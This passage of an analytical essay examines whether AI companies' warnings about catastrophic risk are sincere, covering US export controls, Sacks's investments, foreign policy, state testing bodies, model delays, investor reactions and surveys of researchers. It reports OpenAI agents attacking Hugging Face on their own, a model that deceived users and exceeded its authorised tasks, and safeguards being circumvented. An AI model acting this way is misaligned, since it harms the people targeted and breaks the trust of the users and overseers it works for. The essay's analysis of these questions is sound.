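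On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. That question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge that the companies wanted to form a cartel, since a cartel makes its members richer.

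On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact commits the companies to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and, the same day, backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

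### Inconsistency, rival offices or evidence

The export controls and the hoax posts do not flatly contradict each other. Commerce officials were worried that foreigners would use an American model to break into computers, while Trump was dismissing the idea that AI would take over the world. Trump himself boasted in the September posts that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

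The administration was less consistent about licensing. It disclaimed mandatory licensing on 2 June and required a licence on 12 June. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). A voluntary scheme backed by that threat probably works much like a compulsory one.

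There is good evidence that different offices had conflicting aims. The June order gave Commerce only a consultative role in setting up the tests, yet the bureau restricted Anthropic's models before the tests existed. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not have to. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the reversals to competing pressures, including anxiety about China, uncertainty about what the technology can do and distrust between the government and the companies.

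It is harder to show that agencies exaggerated the threat to gain money or power. Kessler's bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and an alarming new class of product may well have helped the request. But the bureau had added no names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, and Kessler told the hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". An agency that wanted to inflate threats would be unlikely to say that. The federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, which should have gained most from fear of AI hacking, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, and the White House proposed to cut its budget by another $700 million.

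The policy change in the spring looks like a response to evidence. Mythos had abilities that earlier models lacked, and an administration that disliked regulation wrote a testing scheme within two months of the announcement. Later decisions fit the evidence less well. In June the government imposed a binding restriction, apparently because of one reported jailbreak. By September OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face on their own, and the president responded to calls for restraint by dismissing the danger and then accepting a voluntary promise. Officials following the evidence alone would probably have been stricter in September than in June. The government may have had classified reasons for the June order, which outsiders cannot check.

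The interest in staying ahead of China explains this sequence better. Keeping a powerful model away from foreigners protects an American lead, whereas slowing all American companies might lose it, which is the argument Trump made against restraint. The midterm elections may explain why he then agreed to a voluntary pact. AI had become a political liability, and the pact let him show some concern without slowing growth much.

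The administration's dispute with Anthropic may also have played a part. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after it refused to drop limits on the military use of its models. The Brennan Center notes that allies of the administration denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls. The limits on GPT-5.6 partly support this denial, because they show that Anthropic was not the only target. But the administration issued a legal order to Anthropic and only made a request to OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

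### David Sacks's investments and waivers

Sacks was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. He sold some of his holdings, including stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But public documents show that he and his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The New York Times counted at least 449, and the campaign group Public Citizen repeated that figure when it called on him to resign in a statement carried by Common Dreams.

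US criminal law generally forbids federal officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The official responsible for an appointment can waive the ban after judging the interest too small to affect the person's integrity in the job. Sacks received waivers for both AI and cryptocurrency. The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter, dated 5 May, asking the government's ethics office about his crypto holdings. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon given in advance.

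Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold stakes worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". He said the ethics office had approved his waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments. His lawyers accused the Times of ignoring ethics guidance (The Block, *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks*, 2025), and the newspaper stood by its report.

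Sacks made a real sacrifice by selling promising shares early, and this counts in his favour, but it didn't remove his interest in the shares he kept. An official needs a waiver only if he has an interest that the law would otherwise treat as a problem, so a waiver can make his work legal without removing that interest. Sacks therefore had a conflict of interest. Its size is less clear, because the number of investments is a poor guide to their value, and companies "with ties to AI" can include firms that merely use it.

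Most such companies do better if AI grows quickly under light rules, so Sacks had an interest in playing the danger down. It is unclear whether this shaped his advice. The Times found that he had sometimes recommended AI policies that went against national security advice. His investments could explain this, but so could a belief in free markets. Many people with his politics but no shares say the same things about AI. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who wants companies to pause work on superintelligence, told NPR that he saw Sacks's judgment as a "bigger problem" than his conflicts of interest.

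### Britain, the European Union and China

Taking the danger of AI seriously at first brought Britain's government diplomatic standing, because the country could not outspend the United States on AI but could lead on safety. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in 2023 that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. That November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and he set up the AI Safety Institute to test models. The diplomatic benefit need not mean that Sunak exaggerated the danger.

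The Labour government that replaced his in 2024 cared more about growth. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The press release had "unleash growth" in its title and also announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring AI into public services. The government was thus courting a company whose models its institute tests. Three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. Some critics concluded that ministers wanted to please Washington. The timing is some evidence for this, but not proof. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. The institute later funded research into keeping advanced AI under human control, so officials had not stopped worrying about catastrophe despite the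 new name.

The European Union delayed its rules for high-risk AI for both practical and economic reasons. The AI Act's duties for systems such as software that screens job applicants were due to begin in August 2026, but that July the Union postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Commission had correctly argued that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. It had also presented the change as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive, and estimated that its package of digital reforms would save businesses and public bodies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The missing standards would justify a delay on their own, so the delay alone is weak evidence that Europe played down the danger for economic gain.

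The Commission also had an interest in its own powers. Its proposal to ease the rules for companies would also have moved the supervision of more AI systems from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. Not every European rule became looser. From 9 December 2026, the Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove the maker was careless (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

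China's leaders have been open about wanting both growth and control. In 2017 the government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. The drafting of China's 2023 rules on generative AI shows the government's motives more clearly. In April of that year the internet regulator, also the country's chief online censor, published a strict draft on its own. The final version, issued in July by seven agencies including the economic planning commission, exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public, relaxed the requirements for training data and added language encouraging innovation.

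China has kept its requirement that AI services uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party has a strong interest in treating speech that threatens its rule as an AI danger, and a weaker one in publicising accidents at Chinese companies. Yet official Chinese documents also discuss AI escaping human control, which has little to do with censorship. These documents show the reasons the leadership wants people to think it has, and outsiders have few ways to test them. Trump says that only China is happy about restraints on American AI. That gives him a reason to oppose restraints, but not to think the danger is small.

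### What state assessors can publish

A government laboratory that tests AI models is largely free of commercial pressure, because its staff do not earn more when a model sells well. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), sits in the Commerce Department and tests models on a voluntary basis. The institute opposes giving the government a formal veto because it expects any such power to become a political tool. Conner, from the other side of politics, fears that a president could approve one company's model and block its competitor's. Both concerns apply to assessors too, because whoever controls the approval will want test results that support their decision.

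The politicians who oversee CAISI have made their preferences clear. Lutnick gave it its present name in June 2025, removing the word "safety", and said that censorship and regulation in the name of national security had held innovators back. That autumn CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and much easier to hijack than American ones. Lutnick welcomed the result. The finding may well be correct, but its publication doesn't show that the centre could publish a finding he disliked.

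American officials in other fields have been punished for unwelcome findings. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth and cut its figures for the two previous months by 258,000 jobs. Within hours Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the numbers. The figures came out because the bureau publishes on a fixed schedule that a president cannot easily interrupt. An AI assessor has no such schedule, so a finding can be withheld without causing a scandal. The NSA's tests under the June order are secret, and in 2025 the agency went through what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge of its leadership.

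In Britain, some official bodies can contradict ministers because Parliament has protected them by law. In 2017 the head of the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament, publicly rebuked the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, for misusing a figure about payments to the European Union, and kept his job. The AI Security Institute has no comparable protection. It is part of the department for science and technology, whose minister is also responsible for promoting AI. It has still published results likely to be unwelcome to AI companies, reporting in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The institute would face a much harder test of its independence if it found a model unfit for public services just after ministers had agreed to use it there.

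A state assessor can also depend on a foreign government. According to Anthropic, the British institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The American ban on foreign access in June then also covered allied governments' safety institutes. British officials could therefore lose access to a model they were examining because of an American decision in which British ministers had no say.

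## The view that company warnings are sincere, tested against their costs and gains

Critics as far apart as *Jacobin* and the Trump administration have treated the AI companies' warnings as a scheme to make money or win power. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all such stories are "clearly false" and that the alleged schemes would be "incredibly dumb". He argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, that experts without company ties are just as worried, and that some employees gave up shares to speak out.

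Alexander is not neutral. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former employees he cites, both helped to write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity. But most of his evidence is public, so readers can check it without trusting him.

### What the leaders believed before they had companies

The best-documented case is Dario Amodei's. On 27 October 2013 he debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others concerned with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky had co-founded, which by then worked on preventing harm from superintelligent machines. The record runs to 62 pages. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he joined the AI field in 2014, so at the time he had no AI product to sell or AI employer to please. The debate shows that he took the subject seriously, but not how likely he thought a catastrophe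 was.

In 2016 Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that defenders of his sincerity often cite. It is weaker evidence than the debate. He worked at Google by then, and the paper is about accidents with badly designed systems, such as a cleaning robot that shuts off its vision so that it sees no mess. He and his co-authors wrote that they did not need extreme scenarios to discuss such accidents. The paper shows a long-standing interest in keeping AI under control, but Alexander goes too far when he says the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" in those years.

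The most useful evidence comes from 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls, in a New Yorker passage that Alexander quotes, that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei wanted rival laboratories to coordinate about four years before he co-founded Anthropic, so he did not invent the idea to protect its lead. Critics who call his 2026 proposal a cartel may still be right about its effects.

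Other leaders also warned about AI before founding their AI companies. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Elon Musk was warning the public in 2014, nine years before he started xAI. Sam Altman gave his warning in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, although he sounded much less worried as the company grew.

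This chronology is strong evidence against the idea that the companies' interests created their leaders' beliefs, but much weaker evidence about how those interests have influenced the leaders since. Someone who has feared AI for ten years can still choose to mention the danger in one speech and omit it from another, and Altman's record suggests that a founder's public estimate of the danger can change considerably. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, David Krueger, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, told Canadian legislators that the story of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades, but that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

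### Outside experts and people who left

The main experts Alexander cites from outside the companies are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both received the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, who worked for Google for ten years before resigning in 2023 to speak about the danger. Bengio is the better example because he had spent his career mainly in universities. A scientist famous for an invention has little professional reason to announce that it could be catastrophic. Bengio now leads a safety nonprofit that needs donors, but he founded it two years after he changed his mind about the danger.

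Alexander also cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and several people who left AI companies. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, but kept them. Alexander says Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Employees who resign usually keep the shares they have earned and lose the rest, so the amount depends on details Coxon would have to supply.

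These departures show that people with inside knowledge believe the danger is real and will make sacrifices to say so. They are poor evidence that the companies' own statements are sincere, because the people who left often accuse their former employers of recklessness. Coxon could be right about the danger while the chief executives he criticises overstate it to investors or understate it to regulators.

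In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), Dave Karpf writes that the insiders who warn about AI "do believe what they are saying", but that this is no reason for anyone else to believe it. He points out that nearly the whole AI safety community overlaps with the Rationalists, a movement that grew up largely around Yudkowsky's writing. That is a fair reason not to count the views of a hundred members as a hundred independent opinions, but it does not apply to Hinton and Bengio, who came to their worries from decades of research on neural networks.

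### What warning has cost

If the warnings were a ploy, the companies should gain more from them than they lose. Anthropic's most visible loss came in February 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal court found in August that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. The dispute is evidence that Anthropic will lose business over some principles. But the company could have set the same limits without ever mentioning extinction, so its warnings did not cause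 this loss.

Trump's attacks in September were a response to the warnings. After Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump wrote that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" (Sunil, 2026, *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*). A hostile president can do a company great harm, but Trump imposed no new penalty over the next two weeks, and then signed a voluntary safety pact with Anthropic and five others. It is less clear whether the June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models was a response to the warnings. Officials cited a way around one model's safeguards, but they were probably more alert because Anthropic had told them that its models were unusually good at hacking.

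Warnings also create legal risk. Anthropic tells investors in its share prospectus that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Someone suing the company for negligence could quote Amodei to show that it foresaw the harm. No court has yet ordered Anthropic to pay damages because of a warning, so the size of this cost is unknown.

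There is little evidence of lost revenue. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points, but he gives no figures there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced to by circumstances. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. That was slower growth than usual for the company, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames mostly on a run of models that customers disliked and strong competition from OpenAI. There is no sign in those numbers that talk of extinction drove customers away.

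### Delayed models

The losses a company accepts by delaying a model are often better evidence of what it believes about its own products than the losses it accepts by warning about risk.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived users more and had trouble keeping to the tasks they had authorised. OpenAI gave up weeks of sales in a close race, which a company that cared only about looking responsible would prefer to avoid. However, a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and another incident soon after the attack on Hugging Face could have been very expensive. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

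Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay on pacing. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

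Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

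Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months, six weeks is about half of that lead. But commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the pause was a real sacrifice. One suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out without seeing how the company had planned to use its computers. Anthropic also says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work helps the business directly because it protects the model weights, which are among the company's most valuable property.

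The transfer of staff is harder to dismiss as insincere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Those employees would otherwise have been improving the next product, and they would know if the transfers were a sham.

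Anthropic probably gives up much less by waiting 14 days. It decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and it can use its older models to continue the research during the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if the company is six model generations away from losing control, the policy delays that by 84 days. On the same assumption, the wait that Amodei recommends to legislators would delay it by 360 to 540 days. The risk of falling behind rivals is a reasonable argument for making the longer wait a law, but Anthropic has so far accepted only the part of its own proposal that it can easily bear.

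### What warning has earned

Amodei himself writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way. An advantage in recruiting is worth a lot of money in an industry that competes fiercely for a few thousand researchers. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise the company's safety practices because they want the job, which would make the effect look larger than it is. The advantage also comes from a reputation for careful practices, and a company could earn some of that reputation without predicting disaster. But Amodei's account undermines any claim that Anthropic's concern for safety has only cost it money.

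Amodei thinks this gain benefits everyone. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, so that those companies copy the practice. The strategy depends on safety being profitable. If it works as he describes, outsiders will find it harder to tell a sincere company from one that copies the practice only to attract recruits.

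Favourable rules would be another gain, but the companies have won few of them. In the November essay, Amodei asks for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to block models whose abilities exceed their safeguards. Many frontier AI bills cover only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, to spare smaller developers. According to an analysis in Lawfare, start-ups dispute that this frees them from the burden of the rules, so the suspicion remains that large companies would gain.

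The essay does provide a test of the capture theory. Karpf had contrasted Amodei's audits with proposals to hold companies liable for harm, and a company seeking capture should want the audits to protect it from lawsuits. Amodei wrote instead that obeying AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". He also wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, whereas large companies usually prefer a single national rule. Both positions would cost Anthropic money. They are less generous than they may sound, because he supports the existing rule that a company pays when it has been careless, not a stricter rule under which it would pay regardless. Still, they differ considerably from what the capture theory predicts.

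### How investors reacted

Share prices fell on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slower pace, though they should have risen if alarm raises valuations. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 10%, the chipmakers Micron and SK Hynix lost around 7% and 6%, and Nvidia lost more than 3%. Investors seem to have believed that a slowdown was possible and disliked the prospect. But a slowdown that hurts chipmakers could save money for the companies that buy their chips, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time. SoftBank's fall is the closest indication of how investors thought a slowdown would affect OpenAI, though SoftBank also owns most of the chip designer Arm.

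Anthropic's shares instead rose 15.86% on 30 November, after it announced its delay. That added $190 billion to its value in a day, according to Jeong (2026) in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. A share price reflects the revenue that investors expect a company to lose, so they evidently did not see a six-week delay as a heavy sacrifice. But crediting the whole rise to the delay would be a mistake. The shares had dipped below their offering price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters. Reuters also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and investors may have bought shares because this suggested that its models were very capable.

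Economists separate such causes with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, subtract that from its actual change on the day, and average the remainder over many similar events so that unrelated news cancels out. On 30 November the Nasdaq index rose 1.45%, so if Anthropic's shares usually matched the index, their unexplained gain was about 14.4%. But one day is far too little to average out unrelated news, and the shares had traded for only six days before that, which gives little basis for estimating how they normally move.

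There appears to be no published event study of AI companies' warnings, and the nearest research is on other questions. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) includes an event study of model releases, which finds that companies whose shares move closely with AI do better than others around the release dates. Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, links sudden movements in AI shares to acquisitions, product launches and regulation. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to build four measures of news about AI risks, and found that only the misinformation measure was reliably linked to share returns. This doesn't support the idea that investors reward fear of AI in general, but Shen measured news coverage, not what executives said.

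### What companies tell investors

Listeners have reason to doubt a speaker who changes his warnings to suit his audience, even if they don't know his motives. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, describes the company to people who may buy its shares, so its warnings can be compared with those the company gives other audiences. About 69,800 of the prospectus's 240,000 words, or about 29%, describe risks.

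One of those risks is the end of humanity. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full passage, in which Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic adds that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards are incomplete. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

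The length of this list is weak evidence that Anthropic is unusually honest. American law requires a company selling shares to describe the main things that make the investment risky. If it leaves out something important and the shares fall, buyers can sue without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. The company therefore has good reason to add a few lines about a risk when omitting it could cost billions. Amodei had also publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so the company's lawyers could hardly have left the subject out of what it told investors.

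Anthropic also had a commercial reason to reassure investors, because it was about to raise $81 billion. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) calls this the largest share offering on record. Mowshowitz thinks the commercial reason prevailed. He reads the prospectus as "downplaying the danger quite a lot", because it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. The wording supports his reading, since the quoted sentence attributes the concerns to unnamed people, whereas Amodei elsewhere states his own belief and gives a number.

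Extinction may be one of the easier dangers to admit to investors. Suppose an investor expects Anthropic to be worth $1.5 trillion unless AI kills everyone, and puts the chance of that at 10%. Her expected value falls to $1.35 trillion, and in the bad case she would not be alive to bear the loss. A law that permanently halved the company's growth would probably hurt her more. She would therefore most want to examine what Anthropic says it would give up for safety, and Mowshowitz finds that the company plays this down too. In his reading, it tells investors that it will not pace the frontier alone and that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

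Five weeks later Amodei wrote for the public that full recursive self-improvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". This need not contradict the business plan, which could stop short of the full version, defined by Amodei as AI building its successors without human intervention or understanding. But investors heard mainly that the company must use AI to speed up its research, while the public heard mainly that it wants the pace limited.

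Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, points out that the prospectus covers harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He finds that it mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. A prospectus is meant to describe risks to the company, so this focus does not show bad faith, but readers should not treat those 69,800 words as an assessment of the danger to the public. Chakravorti wants companies to file a separate statement of public risks, and he runs a register of AI harms that such statements could draw on.

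Amodei's tone varies even between public statements. In the November essay, he writes of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small", but he has elsewhere put them at up to 25%. He could believe both if he thinks the right choices are far from certain. A reader who saw only the essay would still come away much calmer than one who had heard the percentage.

Google DeepMind gave two accounts of its research within about two months. In October 2026, it said its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's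 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both accounts could be true, since the lab had released new models in between and AI can contribute a lot to research without making it faster than before. But the first would help DeepMind calm people who fear runaway AI, and the second would help it impress people who compare its products with its rivals'. DeepMind could clear this up by repeating its measurements and publishing the results. If its index of capabilities still shows the old rate of progress, Kavukcuoglu was probably exaggerating. METR provided outside evidence on Anthropic in November, when it found that AI was helping the company's models improve nearly twice as fast.

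### From "AI is dangerous" to "we should build it"

Alexander is largely right that the companies did not invent the danger to sell their products. The leaders' early statements, the outside experts and the fall in share prices in September are all evidence of this. But an honest founder with billions of dollars in shares still has a conflict of interest, which may affect some of his conclusions much more than others.

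A company's financial interest probably has the least influence on the general claim that advanced AI is dangerous. Bengio had no company to promote when he began to make that claim, and Meta's leaders, whose financial interest in AI resembles Amodei's, have mostly said the opposite. The interest could still affect how large a company says the danger is, or how soon it expects the danger to arrive.

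The claim that a particular company should build the technology anyway is different, because the company's existence depends on it. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. He calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, and a careful company at the frontier can raise everyone's standards. Roger Dearnaley gave a numerical version of this argument in a comment on the November announcement. In his example, if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it and a 60% chance when a rival does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

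Whether Anthropic should continue depends on the gap between those two figures. If the first is really 65% because Anthropic overrates its own care, and the second is 70% because rivals would feel less hurried without it, the company should stop. Nobody can measure either figure, and the people who estimate them inside the company would lose their jobs and most of their influence if the answer was to stop. They are also a selected group, since someone who thought in 2021 that AI was too dangerous for anyone to build would not have helped to found Anthropic.

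Krueger told the Canadian legislators that AI executives are frightened of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, but generally believe that nothing can. He thinks they are wrong, and that governments could do so by controlling the supply of AI chips. He also named among the executives' motives the wish to "make tons of money" and the belief that somebody else will build the technology if they don't.

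Some people who don't share the companies' interest still agree that they should stay in the race. Alexander argues against AI companies stopping unilaterally, while Mowshowitz and Häggström think the companies should stop. The argument for staying in the race should therefore be judged on its merits. But an outsider has less reason to take a chief executive's word for it than to believe him when he says he is afraid.

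Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. At present that decision would rest largely with the founders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that a special class of shares gives them lasting control, and that they and employees together can overrule the trust that is supposed to protect the company's mission. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their financial motive but leaves them the power to decide. Amodei's proposed law would give part of the decision to an agency, which could block a model or lengthen the wait even if the founders were sure it was safe to go on.

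## Whether employment and funding change estimates of risk

An AI executive can be sincere about the danger and still judge it differently than she would have in another job. Researchers can look for this effect by comparing people who already work in different places, or by randomly assigning people to a side and seeing whether their judgments diverge. Nearly all the evidence about AI comes from the first method, while the randomized experiments concern court cases and bargaining.

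### Surveys of AI researchers

In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% in both industry and academia. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, they contacted everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They received replies from 2,778 people, or 15%, and put this question to some of them.

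The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both industry and academia, which counts against the idea that working in the AI industry strongly changes people's beliefs about it. But equal medians can hide a moderate difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 45% of one group and 35% of the other had answered below 5%, both medians could have been exactly 5%. On a related question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, the industry group was slightly more hopeful. Its median probability for an "extremely good" outcome was 12.75%, against 10% in academia. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both groups.

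Estimates varied more with other factors than with respondents' employers. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. The question's wording also affected estimates. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents only about extinction through a failure to control AI, the median rose to 10%, even though that cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. An employer's influence of two or three percentage points would be hard to detect among effects of this size.

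The survey's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also had a view on the subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that everyone who finished the survey answered two questions about existential risk, and that four differently worded questions produced similar medians. The similar medians make it unlikely that the result was a fluke of one question's wording, but all four questions prompted respondents to think about extinction.

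Researchers at University College London (UCL) instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most and let them answer in their own words. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk and another 4% named the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use came first, at 11%. The share naming existential risk was about the same in industry and academia. Karanam calls the results a corrective to media hype. They are consistent with the earlier survey, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about the fake videos she sees every day. A funder could therefore get an alarming headline by paying for a question about probability, or a calming one by paying for a question about the main worry, without tampering with the answers.

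In September 2026 AI Impacts published a newer wave of its survey, with answers from 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", without separating industry researchers from academics. The answers predate the attack on Hugging Face and most of the other events that made the companies' warnings famous.

### Safety researchers and mixed panels

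Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and counted safety researchers as a separate group. The respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
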